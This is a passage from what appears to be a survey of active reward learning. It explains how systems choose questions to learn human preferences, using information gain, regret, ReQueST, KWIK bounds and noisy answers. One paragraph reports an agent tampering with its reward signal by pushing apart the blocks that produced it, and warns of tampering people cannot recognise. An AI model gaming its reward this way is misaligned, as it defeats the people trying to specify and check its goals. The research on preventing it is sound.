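Fifteen people then judged trajectories in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and twelve judged the movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those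 two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each of the two reward functions the robot had learned from their answers, and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

The samples were small, and the participants had ranked a list of features beforehand to help them stay consistent. The result is still useful because the easier questions could well have been less informative but were not. The method depends on the answer model. If a person finds a choice difficult for a reason the model leaves out, such as never having thought about the matter, the question will still count as easy under the formula.

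Bıyık and colleagues also let each question carry a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract this from the information gain. They prove that the robot should stop when even the best remaining question scores below zero. Because information is measured in bits and time in seconds, someone has to decide how many seconds a bit is worth. In their simulations, the researchers tuned this exchange rate on 100 simulated users.

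### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* needs no such exchange rate, because it measures an answer by how much better the system then acts:

VOI(Q) = E[best expected reward after hearing q] − best expected reward without asking

For example, someone tells an AI assistant to tidy a shared folder, and the assistant wonders whether to delete the old drafts. Four interpretations are equally likely. Under B, C and D the person wants the drafts gone, each time for a different reason, and deleting them earns 1. Under A a colleague still needs them, and deleting them loses 10. Leaving them alone earns 0 whatever the interpretation. Without asking, deletion has an expected reward of (1 + 1 + 1 − 10)/4 = −1.75, so the assistant should leave the drafts where they are. It has time for one question:

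| Question | Answer | Chance | Best action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, versus C or D? | A or B | 50% | Leave | 0 |
| | C or D | 50% | Delete | 1 |
| A or not? | A | 25% | Leave | 0 |
| | Not A | 75% | Delete | 1 |

"A or B, versus C or D?" yields one bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can yield. But if the answer is "A or B", deletion would lose 4.5 on average, so the assistant still shouldn't delete. Deletion gains 1 only if the answer is "C or D", so the question is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. "A or not?" yields only 0.81 bits, because the answer is probably "not A". But it is the better question, because it is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

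"A or not?" is also as good as any question could be. If the assistant learned the exact interpretation, it would delete the drafts under B, C and D and leave them under A, which again earns 0.75 on average. After "A or not?", it still lacks an average of 1.19 bits of information about the interpretation, but that information wouldn't change what it does, since it concerns only why the person wants the drafts gone. An assistant guided by information gain could do equally well by asking a second question whenever the first answer is "A or B", but it would ask an average of one and a half questions instead of one.

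The value of information can also mislead an assistant that looks only one question ahead. Suppose that deleting the drafts earns 1 under D and loses 10 under the other three interpretations, and that each question can only split the interpretations two against two. Even after the answer "C or D", deleting would have an expected loss of 4.5, so the assistant would leave the drafts alone whatever it heard. Each question is therefore worth zero by itself, but two together would show whether D is correct and be worth 0.25. An assistant that asks only when the next answer is worth something would never ask the first question, whereas one guided by information gain would ask both.

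A more practical difficulty is the amount of computation. For every possible answer to every possible query, the system would have to work out its new best policy and how well that policy would do. It would also have to know the situations in which people will use it. Designers of real systems therefore settle for substitutes for the full calculation.

The choice of substitute matters because questions chosen by information gain can take up a person's time with the wrong uncertainty. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticizes information gain on these grounds in ordinary machine learning, where the formula usually measures uncertainty about a model's internal parameters. Knowing more about the parameters doesn't necessarily improve the predictions people need, and the formula ignores which inputs the model will receive. The reasons for deleting the drafts are a small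 example of information that doesn't help.

### Regret

*Regret* is a cheaper substitute that still concerns behaviour. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, give each path a cost, so that lower is better. For two hypotheses a and b, they define

r(a, b) = (cost of a's best path, judged by b) / (cost of b's best path, judged by b).

This is how badly off a person with goal b would be if the robot had learned a instead. The robot looks for the pair of hypotheses with the highest score

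P(a) · P(b) · [r(a, b) + r(b, a)],

shows the person the best path under each, and asks which they prefer.

For example, a delivery robot might be able to cross a lawn or go round it. Going round has a penalty of 10 whether or not the owner cares about the grass, while crossing has a penalty of 30 if they care and 8 if they don't. Crossing when the owner cares gives a ratio of 30/10 = 3, and going round when they don't gives 10/8 = 1.25, for a total of 4.25. Two hypotheses that lead to the same path would score only 2, however different their weights, so the robot would ask about the grass first. In the shared folder example, with regret measured as a difference in reward rather than a ratio, the person would be asked under the same rule to choose between deleting the drafts and leaving them, which amounts to "A or not?"

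Wilde and colleagues compared regret with information gain on simulated users. In the driving task from the earlier research, which has four features, the two did about equally well, although regret learned the weights less accurately. With more features, regret did better. In a task where a robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that the user liked or disliked, regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 15 per cent after eight. The regret questions were also easier in the driving task, where the simulated user's chance of answering correctly averaged 94 per cent, against 84 per cent for information gain. Two paths that differ greatly in cost are easy to choose between, so the regret formula produces easy questions without a term for easiness.

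A robot that learns only what matters for one task can do badly when the task changes. In the driving scenes, a robot that had learned to drive well in one scene usually drove well in others (the errors had a correlation of 0.92). In the building there was no correlation, because a robot that had learned about the areas along one route had learned nothing about the rest. A system that will get new tasks may therefore need answers that seem irrelevant to the current one.

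### Learning rewards only up to behaviour

The method also needs a planner that can find the best path for any reward function, which is often unavailable. Ellis and colleagues get round this by letting the designer decide what it means for two reward functions to be alike. The designer supplies a measure f(ω, ω′) that is high when two hypotheses are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The system then asks the query after which two hypotheses drawn at random from its updated belief would be most alike on average. Written out, it picks the Q that maximises

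Σ E[P(q | Q, ω) · P(q | Q, ω′) · f(ω, ω′)] / P(q | Q),

where the sum again runs over the possible answers and E averages over pairs of hypotheses from the current belief. A pair counts towards an answer only to the extent that both members predict it. The system can therefore score a query without working out a new belief for each answer.

For the assistant and the drafts, let f be 1 if two interpretations recommend the same action and 0 otherwise. After "A or not?", any two surviving interpretations recommend the same action, so the score is 1. After the other question, the answer "A or B" leaves two interpretations that recommend different actions, so two random draws agree only half the time. This lowers the score to 0.75, so the system would ask "A or not?" instead. This f ignores the stakes, treating a loss of 10 the same as a loss of 0.1, but the designer can choose one that accounts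 for them.

Ellis and colleagues compared reward functions in three ways: by the answers they predict people will give, by how they rank trajectories, and by a distance called EPIC. EPIC treats two reward functions as the same if they differ only by potential shaping, as the two for the robot vacuum cleaner did. Information gain is the special case of the general formula where every difference between hypotheses matters.

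The advantage was clearest when the robot learned in one setting and worked in another. In one simulation, a robot arm learned from comparisons where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers wanted the result to suit a different make of arm. The designer can compute the three measures on the second arm's movements, whereas plain information gain accounts only for the first arm. All three measures beat information gain in this simulation, and the improvement across the experiments was as high as 85 per cent.

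### Comparisons for language models

Developers of language models collect comparisons on a much larger scale. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. Each choice gives at most one bit of information, so it seems that choosing the pairs well could help a lot.

Ellis and colleagues tested their method on Reddit comments. The system compared comments from a veterinary questions forum, and the researchers checked whether the standard of good writing it learned carried over to a philosophy forum. The test mimics a common situation in which people can easily judge simple texts but struggle with long or specialised ones. For the same number of comparisons, the two measures they could apply to text matched the intended standard better than information gain did.

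This is weak evidence of how much labelling a developer would save, because a program answered the questions instead of people. It answered according to 50 "views on writing quality" that the researchers drew at random, each a set of weights on about a dozen measures such as readability, sentiment and relevance. The method also keeps a probability distribution over all the weights. This is manageable for a dozen weights, but a real reward model is a large neural network, and Ellis and colleagues leave the extension to deep networks for future work.

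Large projects also need to send out many questions at once, because waiting for a computer to choose the next pair after every answer is too slow. As Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2022) explain in *APReL*, a software library that collects these methods for robots, the hundred highest-scoring queries would be nearly the same question, so the first answer would make most of the others redundant. The library therefore starts with a larger set of high-scoring queries and selects a varied batch from it. One simple way is to find the two most similar queries, drop the one with the lower score, and repeat until the batch is small enough. Batching makes each question somewhat less efficient, because the system can't adapt within a batch, but it saves waiting time.

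### Asking a designer to choose between reward functions

A query can ask a system's designer to choose between reward functions without showing any behaviour, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's example, Alice is building an assistant that books flights. She tells it to minimise the price, and it picks a cheap flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, it picks the 7-dollar nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. But she also dislikes overnight flights and forgot to mention this because the assistant never chose one while she was watching. It then books an overnight flight when choosing from the next day's flights.

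An earlier method, inverse reward design, already treats Alice's reward function as evidence rather than as an order. It assumes only that she chose something that works well on the flights she had in front of her:

P(w | r\*) ∝ exp(β · E[r\*(ξ)])

Here w is the reward function Alice wrote down and r\* is the one she has in mind. ξ is the behaviour that w produces in training, and β measures how reliably she picks a good w. This makes the assistant suitably unsure about overnight flights, but the assistant can't learn from it what Alice thinks of them.

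Active Inverse Reward Design finds out by limiting her to a small set of options, so that she has to compare outcomes that are all second best. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would book a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. She picks the one that leads to the daytime flight, and the assistant learns that an overnight flight bothers her more than paying 2 dollars more. If she could choose any reward function, she would always choose one that leads to the 7-dollar flight she wants, and the assistant would not learn how she compares the other two.

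The method chooses each set by information gain. It can also present a *feature query*, which fixes most of the weights and lets Alice set one or a few, perhaps with a slider, while she watches how the assistant's choices change.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two tasks. One was a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, an agent moved around a grid with 20 objects and had to approach the "hot" ones and avoid the "cold" ones. The system started with a million candidate reward functions, asked 20 questions and was then tested in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small sets did better than the original method after as few as five questions. Actively chosen sets did better still and often identified the true reward function completely.

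In one test, realizability failed because the true reward function included interactions between features, but one version of the system considered only simple weighted sums. That version became very confident and then performed badly in the new environments. A version that allowed for interactions did well, although its questions were still about simple weighted sums. So it seems to matter more that the system can represent the right goal than that its questions can express it. The method also can't learn about features missing from the training environment. If no flights in training were overnight, none of Alice's choices would reveal that she dislikes overnight flights.

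### Inventing the situation to ask about

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) goes further by generating situations that the training environment may never produce. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading towards several people and the driver can divert it to a track where it will hit only one.

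Suppose that in every training example, either a track is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group. A consequentialist, who wants as few people as possible to be harmed, and a deontologist, who objects to actively harming someone, would both send the train to an empty track if there is one and otherwise leave it alone. ReQueST would construct the missing case, in which there are people on both tracks and the train is heading for the larger group, and ask about that.

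To do this, the system first learns to predict how its environment behaves, which gives it a kind of simulator. It also trains an ensemble of reward models on the labels it has so far. It then invents four types of trajectory:

- Trajectories on which the reward models disagree most, measured by the committee formula D.
- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward. If the person says that one of them is bad, the system has found a mistake that it would otherwise have exploited.
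- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of dangerous behaviour that are rare in ordinary data.
- Trajectories as different as possible from those already labelled. These help early on, when the ensemble's estimates of its own uncertainty are poor.

A search for extreme cases can easily produce nonsense, such as a picture of static. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism, and looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

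J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is the score for one of the four types and p(τ) is how likely the learned simulator considers the trajectory. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for unlikely ones. With λ at zero, anything goes. With a very high λ, the system can show only what the simulator considers feasible.

The best setting of λ depended on the task. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then had to start in the opposite corner, close to a trap it had never seen. λ had to be zero there, because no realistic trajectory from the first corner led to the trap. In a car-racing game, the strictest setting worked best, because unrealistic pictures of the road were hard to interpret. The usefulness of the four query types also varied by task. Leaving out the disagreement queries reduced performance in navigation and in a test with handwritten digits.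 In the racing game, leaving out the low-reward queries reduced performance the most, because without them the car rarely left the road.

The navigation task also showed why high-reward queries help. The agent's first examples led up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model predicted that going further in that direction would be better still. ReQueST showed the user positions in the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the model before any agent acted on the mistake. By the end, the model recognised every unsafe position and its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on real trajectories from the first corner failed 75 per cent of the time. But in the environment where the reward models had been trained, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes worse, so invented cases are useful mainly when the agent will face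 conditions that differ from those in training.

All the users in these tests were programs that knew the true reward function. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced them with people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena with no walls to stop it falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn a simulator. Judging invented video clips took one more contractor-day and a further two hours. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how good the situation was from moment to moment.

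The system committed 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training than a conventional method, and all of its unsafe acts were mistakes the contractors made as they explored. The conventional agent fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. It learned to collect all three apples, whereas the ReQueST agent collected two on average. When contractors gave simple labels of "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" instead of curves, the ReQueST agent barely collected one apple. More feedback stopped helping after about 250 curves.

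This is good evidence that people can judge invented clips, but weaker evidence about settling ambiguous goals. The first 500 clips showed random actions and the next 200 showed behavior that the reward model scored highest or lowest, so the system didn't choose any of them by disagreement. The researchers had also already settled the goal. The contractors had instructions to base their curves on the distance to the nearest apple and to mark anything near the edge as bad, so nobody had to decide a case like the trolley problem.

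In a second arena, two red blocks carried the agent's reward signal, and moving them apart increased it. The conventional agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because the contractors had marked contact with the blocks as bad. They could recognise this contact because the blocks were in plain view. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways of tampering that people can't recognise, and someone watching a clip of it might well draw a high curve.

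## How many questions are needed

The number of questions needed depends above all on whether the system can choose its own cases. A robot that invents video clips can show people whichever clip would teach it most. A spam filter has to deal with whatever messages arrive, and can only choose whether to sort each one itself or pass it to a person. The same set of goal hypotheses can take ten questions to settle in the first setting and a thousand in the second.

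### When the system chooses its questions

Suppose a classifier must learn which of 1,023 unlabelled photographs a person would call "tank". The person calls every picture above a certain brightness a tank, but the classifier isn't given that level. With the pictures ordered from darkest to brightest, the switch from "not a tank" to "tank" can come at 1,024 places, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. Asking the person about the middle picture rules out half of them, whatever the answer. Halving the remainder with each further question leaves one hypothesis after ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. No method can guarantee finding the right hypothesis in fewer yes-or-no questions.

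Now suppose that at most one of the photographs shows a tank. There are again 1,024 hypotheses (one for each photograph, plus "none of them"), but learning that a photograph doesn't show a tank rules out only one. If none of them shows a tank, the system has to ask about all 1,023 to be sure. If every hypothesis is equally likely, it needs about 512 questions on average. Finding a single rare exception to a goal is the same kind of problem, and people's goals seem to have many rare exceptions.

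These examples are close to the two extremes in Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), which shows that well-chosen questions may help enormously or not at all. The paper also describes a case in between, where the pictures lie around a circle and each hypothesis separates the tanks from the rest with a straight line. A line can cut off a single picture, so in the worst case the system needs every label. But most lines cut off a large group, which is easy to find, so the average number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of pictures.

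Most practical systems use a *greedy* strategy. Like the committee vote, it picks the question that splits the hypotheses most evenly, but it weights each hypothesis by its probability. Dasgupta proves that when all hypotheses are equally likely, the greedy strategy needs on average at most 4 ln|H| times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. For 1,024 hypotheses, the factor is about 28. The bound is loose (the greedy strategy is optimal in the brightness example), but before this result researchers often called the strategy optimal without proof that it came close.

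The greedy strategy isn't optimal, because an even split now can leave hypotheses that are hard to separate later. The hypotheses may come in clusters that are each easy to search once the system knows which one is right. But the question that identifies the right cluster may look poor by itself, so the greedy strategy doesn't ask it first. Very unequal starting probabilities make this worse. Dasgupta constructs a family of cases with 2*n* + 1 hypotheses in which the best strategy averages fewer than three questions and the greedy one averages at least *n*/2. With 201 hypotheses, the greedy strategy averages at least 50 questions.

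The type of question is also part of the trouble with the single tank. If the system could ask "Is there a tank anywhere in these 512 pictures?", it could halve the hypotheses again. It could also propose a rule, such as "None of these pictures shows a tank", and ask for a counterexample. The person could then point to the picture that does show one. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) adds such requests to ordinary labelling, and in some problems they reduce the number of questions exponentially. But the person has to understand the rule to find its exceptions, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that this will require more transparent hypotheses as systems grow more complex.

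### A measure of how fast disagreement shrinks

Learning theorists use the *disagreement coefficient*, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, to judge in advance whether a problem is more like the brightness example or the single tank. To calculate it, they consider all the hypotheses that differ from the right one on at most a share *r* of the cases. They then find the share of cases on which these hypotheses do not all agree, and divide it by *r*. The coefficient is the highest value this ratio reaches for any *r*.

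In the brightness example, a hypothesis that is wrong about at most 1 per cent of the pictures puts the switch at most 1 per cent too high or too low. Together, these hypotheses disagree about only 2 per cent of the pictures, so the coefficient is about 2. If the right answer is that no picture shows a tank, each rival hypothesis is wrong about one picture in 1,023, but together they disagree about every picture, so the coefficient is 1,023. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) uses an example of the same form to show that the coefficient can equal the number of cases a person has to label.

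In *Activized Learning* (2011), Hanneke informally describes the coefficient as measuring how fast the region of disagreement collapses. When the coefficient is small, fewer cases remain in dispute as the hypotheses improve, and the system can ask only about those cases. Each halving of the error then takes roughly the same number of questions. A system that gets labels for random cases has to wait longer and longer for a useful label as its error falls.

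Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, apply this idea to rewards. Their system keeps a set of reward functions, looks for pairs of robot movements that these would rank differently, and asks which movement is better. If every answer is correct, the number of comparisons is at most of the order of

ζ · (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) · log(1/ε).

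Here ζ is the disagreement coefficient, ε is the share of comparisons that the learned reward may still get wrong, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of model is. The log(1/ε) term is encouraging because cutting the error rate tenfold adds questions rather than multiplying their number by ten. But d is very large for a neural network, so nobody could use the formula to predict how long a participant's session will last.

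### Stopping when the decision is clear

All these counts are of the questions needed to find the right hypothesis, or one very close to it. The gardener in the vegetable bed didn't need to know which hypothesis was right, because weeding the bed was the better job under either one. With 1,024 hypotheses but only two possible actions, a single question might be enough if it separates the hypotheses that favour one action from those that favour the other.

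In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) turn this into a stopping rule. They group the hypotheses into *decision regions*, each containing every hypothesis for which a particular decision would succeed. The regions can overlap, since several decisions may suit the same hypothesis. The system stops asking questions as soon as one region contains all the hypotheses that haven't been ruled out.

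To choose questions, Javdani and colleagues' method links groups of hypotheses that no single decision would suit. Each answer eliminates some hypotheses and cuts the links attached to them, and the method asks the question expected to cut the most links. Once no links remain, a single decision suits all the remaining hypotheses. Javdani and colleagues prove that the method needs at most k ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis and k grows with the overlap between the sets of hypotheses that different decisions suit.

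One test of the method used a database of 1,682 films. A simulated user had one film in mind, and the system showed two films at a time and asked which was closer to it. Identifying the exact film would take at least 10.7 yes-or-no questions on average. But the user accepted any film from a suitable group, and with eight groups the method needed 6.7 questions. The greedy halving strategy needed 8.5 with the same stopping rule.

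A strategy based on the value of information took 10.3 questions, probably because it looked only one question ahead, like the assistant with the old drafts. The same strategy did about as well as the new method when a robot had to find a button by touch, which usually took only two or three touches.

The amount of computation the new method needs grows exponentially with k, and its guarantee assumes that the answers contain no errors.

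### When the world supplies the cases

A system at work rarely gets to pick its cases. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh designed a framework for this situation, called KWIK for "knows what it knows", and it is the precedent that Taylor and colleagues had in mind when they asked for systems that make no significant mistakes. As Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set it out, a run goes as follows:

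1. The learner receives a set of hypotheses H, a tolerance ε and a permitted risk of failure δ. The environment secretly picks the true hypothesis from H.
2. The environment presents a case. It may choose any case it likes, including the least helpful one.
3. The learner either predicts the answer or replies "I don't know".
4. If it predicts, it must be within ε of the truth. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of a failed run must not exceed δ.
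5. If it replies "I don't know", it gets to see the answer, possibly with some random error.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for as long as cases arrive. The learner must also keep the number of times it answers "I don't know" below a limit fixed in advance, however many cases there are. Otherwise it could avoid every mistake by never making a prediction.

The freedom in step 2 makes the framework demanding, but also attractive for safety, because the guarantee still holds when an army starts to disguise its tanks.

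The simplest KWIK method is the *enumeration algorithm*, which works when H is finite and the answers contain no errors. It applies the basic loop to cases as they arrive. If the surviving hypotheses all give the same answer for a case, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", receives the true answer, and discards every hypothesis that the true answer contradicts.

The true hypothesis is in H at the start, and a correct answer never removes it. So whenever the remaining hypotheses agree, their prediction is right. Whenever the learner says "I don't know", at least two of them disagree, so the correct answer removes at least one. Since the true hypothesis always stays, the learner can say "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

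Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar where one regular customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either man is but wants to predict each night whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, so an owner who memorised the outcome for each group might have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm returns "I don't know" at most 89 times.

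With three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses. On the first evening Ann and Bob come in. The two hypotheses in which Cal is the peacemaker and either Ann or Bob is the troublemaker predict a fight. The other four predict a quiet night, so the owner doesn't know which to expect. A fight breaks out, which means Cal must be the peacemaker. The owner can now predict a quiet night for any group that includes Cal, without knowing whether Ann or Bob is the troublemaker. So a KWIK learner, too, only has to resolve the disagreements it encounters.

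The bound of |H| − 1 can't be improved in general, even for very simple hypotheses. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) point out in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that it is exact for rules with a single cut-off, such as the brightness rule. Suppose the 1,023 photographs arrive brightest first, and the correct cut-off is below the darkest one. For the first photograph, every hypothesis predicts "tank" except the one that puts the cut-off above all the pictures. The learner isn't allowed to guess, so it asks, and the answer removes only that hypothesis. The same happens with every later picture, so the learner asks 1,023 questions. It would have needed only ten if it could have picked the pictures itself. A camera filming a field as night falls would deliver its pictures in roughly this order, so the problem can arise without an adversary.

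All these guarantees assume realizability. If the best available hypothesis still disagrees with the person on 2 per cent of cases, then according to *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), the number of labels must, in the worst case, keep growing in proportion to 2 per cent of all the cases seen. Taylor and colleagues report that in a version of KWIK without the assumption, even simple linear rules may take a number of labels exponential in the number of features. The number of questions can't be used to detect that the assumption has failed, because a standard KWIK learner must keep to its limit on "I don't know"s even when the truth lies outside H. After reaching that limit, it may be confidently wrong.

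### Infinitely many hypotheses

The bound |H| − 1 is useless when there are infinitely many hypotheses, but some infinite sets still need only a few questions. Li and colleagues describe a traveller in a network of roads. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights that the traveller doesn't know. If a road with features (1, 1, 1) has cost 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) has cost 1, then a road with features (0, 1, 1) must have cost 2, whatever the weights are, because its features are the difference between the other two. These costs don't determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), so the traveller should say "I don't know". Once the traveller learns that this cost is 0, they can work out all three weights (1, 2 and 0) and never have to ask again.

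Someone who guessed would be worse off. The weights (1, 1, 1) also fit the first two roads, and they make the route already travelled, at a cost of 13, look cheapest. The traveller would keep taking it and never discover the route that costs 12.

Each "I don't know" adds a combination of features that the earlier ones couldn't produce, so with *d* features there can be at most *d* such answers. A reward function that adds up weighted features has the same form. So if a person could state exact scores, a robot learning a reward function with three features would need three answers, even though it starts with infinitely many hypotheses.

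Random error in the answers raises the bound on the number of questions from *d* to roughly d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features then multiplies the bound by eight, and doubling the precision multiplies it by sixteen.

In Li and colleagues' simplest example, a learner estimates how often a biased coin lands heads, and sees one toss each time it says "I don't know". To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) tosses. At 95 per cent confidence, that means 185 tosses to be within ten percentage points and 738 to be within five. A system estimating how often people prefer one answer to another would need the same number of human judgements for a single pair of answers.

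### Rules that take exponentially many questions

Other simple rules are hard for a KWIK learner even without errors. For example, a robot cook might serve a guest who dislikes some of 40 ingredients and rejects any dish that contains a disliked one. The guest's rule is a *conjunction*, a rule that requires several conditions at once, because a dish must have no anchovies, no coriander, and so on through the guest's list.

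If the guest accepts a dish, every ingredient in it is fine. A rejection shows only that at least one ingredient is at fault. The cook may get one uninformative rejection after another, and can't start predicting them because another combination might be acceptable. Li and colleagues state that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions for *n* conditions, which is about a million for 40 ingredients.

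But a cook who refuses every doubtful dish makes at most 41 mistakes. Each mistake is refusing a dish the guest would have eaten, and it shows that all the ingredients in that dish are safe. The million questions are needed only if the cook must never be wrong in either direction. Under KWIK, a refused dinner counts as just as bad a failure as a poisoned guest. Where excessive caution does little harm, that seems the wrong standard, and it makes some easy goals look impossible to learn.

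### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many questions a learner could save if it was allowed a few mistakes. For each new case, the learner counts how many hypotheses predict each answer. With 1,024 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, it gives the majority answer if fewer than 32 hypotheses (the square root of 1,024) disagree. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

Each "I don't know" then removes at least 32 hypotheses, so the learner can say it at most 32 times before its first mistake. If it makes that mistake, the correct hypothesis was in the minority, which had fewer than 32 members. The learner then switches to the enumeration algorithm and needs at most about 30 more questions. The total is about 64 questions instead of 1,023, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers it to about √(2|H|), or 45.

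The arithmetic is the same as in the well-known two-egg puzzle, where a broken egg corresponds to a mistake. The goal is to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg would have to try every floor from the bottom up. A second egg lets them skip floors until the first one breaks and then test the floors in between, so a building with 100 floors takes at most 14 drops.

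With *k* permitted mistakes, the general bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For 1,024 hypotheses it gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Most "I don't know"s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 45 (with the adjusted threshold) |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 (always follow the majority) |

Allowing one mistake saves almost a thousand questions, and allowing a second saves only fifteen more. This trade is worthwhile if a mistake is as bad as asking ten questions. It is terrible if a mistake can't be undone, and that case calls for different guarantees.

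For some rules, the learner can also control which kind of mistake it makes. With another of Sayedi and colleagues' algorithms, the cook may refuse a dish the guest would have accepted, but it never serves one with a disliked ingredient. If the cook is unsure about exactly one ingredient in a dish, it asks, and the answer settles that ingredient. If it is unsure about two or more, it refuses the dish without asking. If the refusal is a mistake, all the doubtful ingredients are fine, so each mistake settles at least two. With 40 ingredients and M mistakes, the cook asks at most 40 − 2M questions. Mistakes and questions together never exceed 40, compared with a million questions for the cook that is never wrong.

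Unlike KWIK, these savings require the learner to see the true answer after every case, even when it made a prediction. A weather forecaster gets that answer automatically. When the person's own judgement is the only source of the answer, someone has to notice that the robot turned down a good dish and tell it. A person who has to check every decision saves little work, even if the system rarely asks questions.

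*Disagreement-Based Active Learning in Online Settings* (Huang, Salgia and Zhao, 2022) studies a related compromise in which the learner sees a label only if it asks. The learner tries to ask as little as possible while keeping its total number of errors within a limit, but the analysis assumes that cases are drawn from a probability distribution rather than chosen by an adversary.

### When some answers are wrong

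People make mistakes too. Suppose that a person gives the wrong answer to 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions, at random and independently each time. The most that one answer can then convey is

1 − H(0.1) = 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits,

where H is the entropy from the formula for information gain. The answer to a perfectly balanced question carries one bit, but 0.47 bits of that are uncertainty about whether the person has slipped. Telling 1,024 hypotheses apart takes ten bits, so the system needs about 10/0.53 ≈ 19 questions on average instead of ten, even if it chooses every one of them perfectly. Higher error rates are much worse:

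| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Questions for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 |

To get close to these figures, the system has to update its beliefs rather than eliminate hypotheses. Elimination needs all ten answers to be right, which happens only 35 per cent of the time at an error rate of 10 per cent. The system could ask every question three times and go with the majority, but that takes 30 questions and still identifies the wrong hypothesis a quarter of the time. Asking each question five times takes 50 questions and fails in about 8 per cent of cases. Belief updating does better because it can ask extra questions only where earlier answers conflict.

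Xie and colleagues keep elimination but allow for some wrong answers. Their system collects ten comparisons at a time and discards a reward function only if it contradicts too many of them. If the designer expects at most two wrong answers in ten, the system keeps a reward function that fits eight of the answers. It won't discard the true reward function as long as no batch contains more errors than the designer allowed for.

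In simulated tests, a program answered the questions and reversed a fixed share of its answers. On a task where a simulated figure had to learn to walk, an established method scored 444 with perfect answers but only 277 when 30 per cent were wrong. The forgiving method, which allows for wrong answers, fell from 459 to 417. A robot that knew the true reward scored 473. In these main tests, the error rate the forgiving method assumed matched the real one exactly, which no designer could count on. But in another test, with 20 per cent of answers wrong, assuming 30 per cent did little harm, while assuming zero made the results much worse. So it seems better to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it, though a more cautious system presumably has to ask more questions.

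The calculation with 19 questions assumes that the person's errors are independent. If the person misreads the situation in the same way each time, asking three times produces the same wrong answer three times. A system that started out undecided and assumed independent errors at a rate of 10 per cent would then assign that wrong answer a probability of 99.9 per cent. Repeating the question corrects slips of attention but not misunderstandings, which one would expect in unfamiliar cases.

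Inattention also increases the number of questions needed. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that people's choices between two options may look almost random either because the options are nearly equal or because people were hardly paying attention to a large difference. In its model, learning depends on the total amount of attended information rather than the number of labels. For small differences, the information in an answer is proportional to the square of the person's attention, so someone who is half as attentive has to answer four times as many questions. Without a minimum level of attention, no fixed number of answers can guarantee even the right order of two options.

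### Learning a reward across many tasks

A system that works for the same person for years carries out a long series of tasks, so it is useful for it to learn what that person cares about in all of them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* splits the reward into two parts. One is specific to the task, such as getting a car into a parking space, and is given to the system. The other is the same in every task, such as courtesy towards other drivers, and the system has to learn it from demonstrations.

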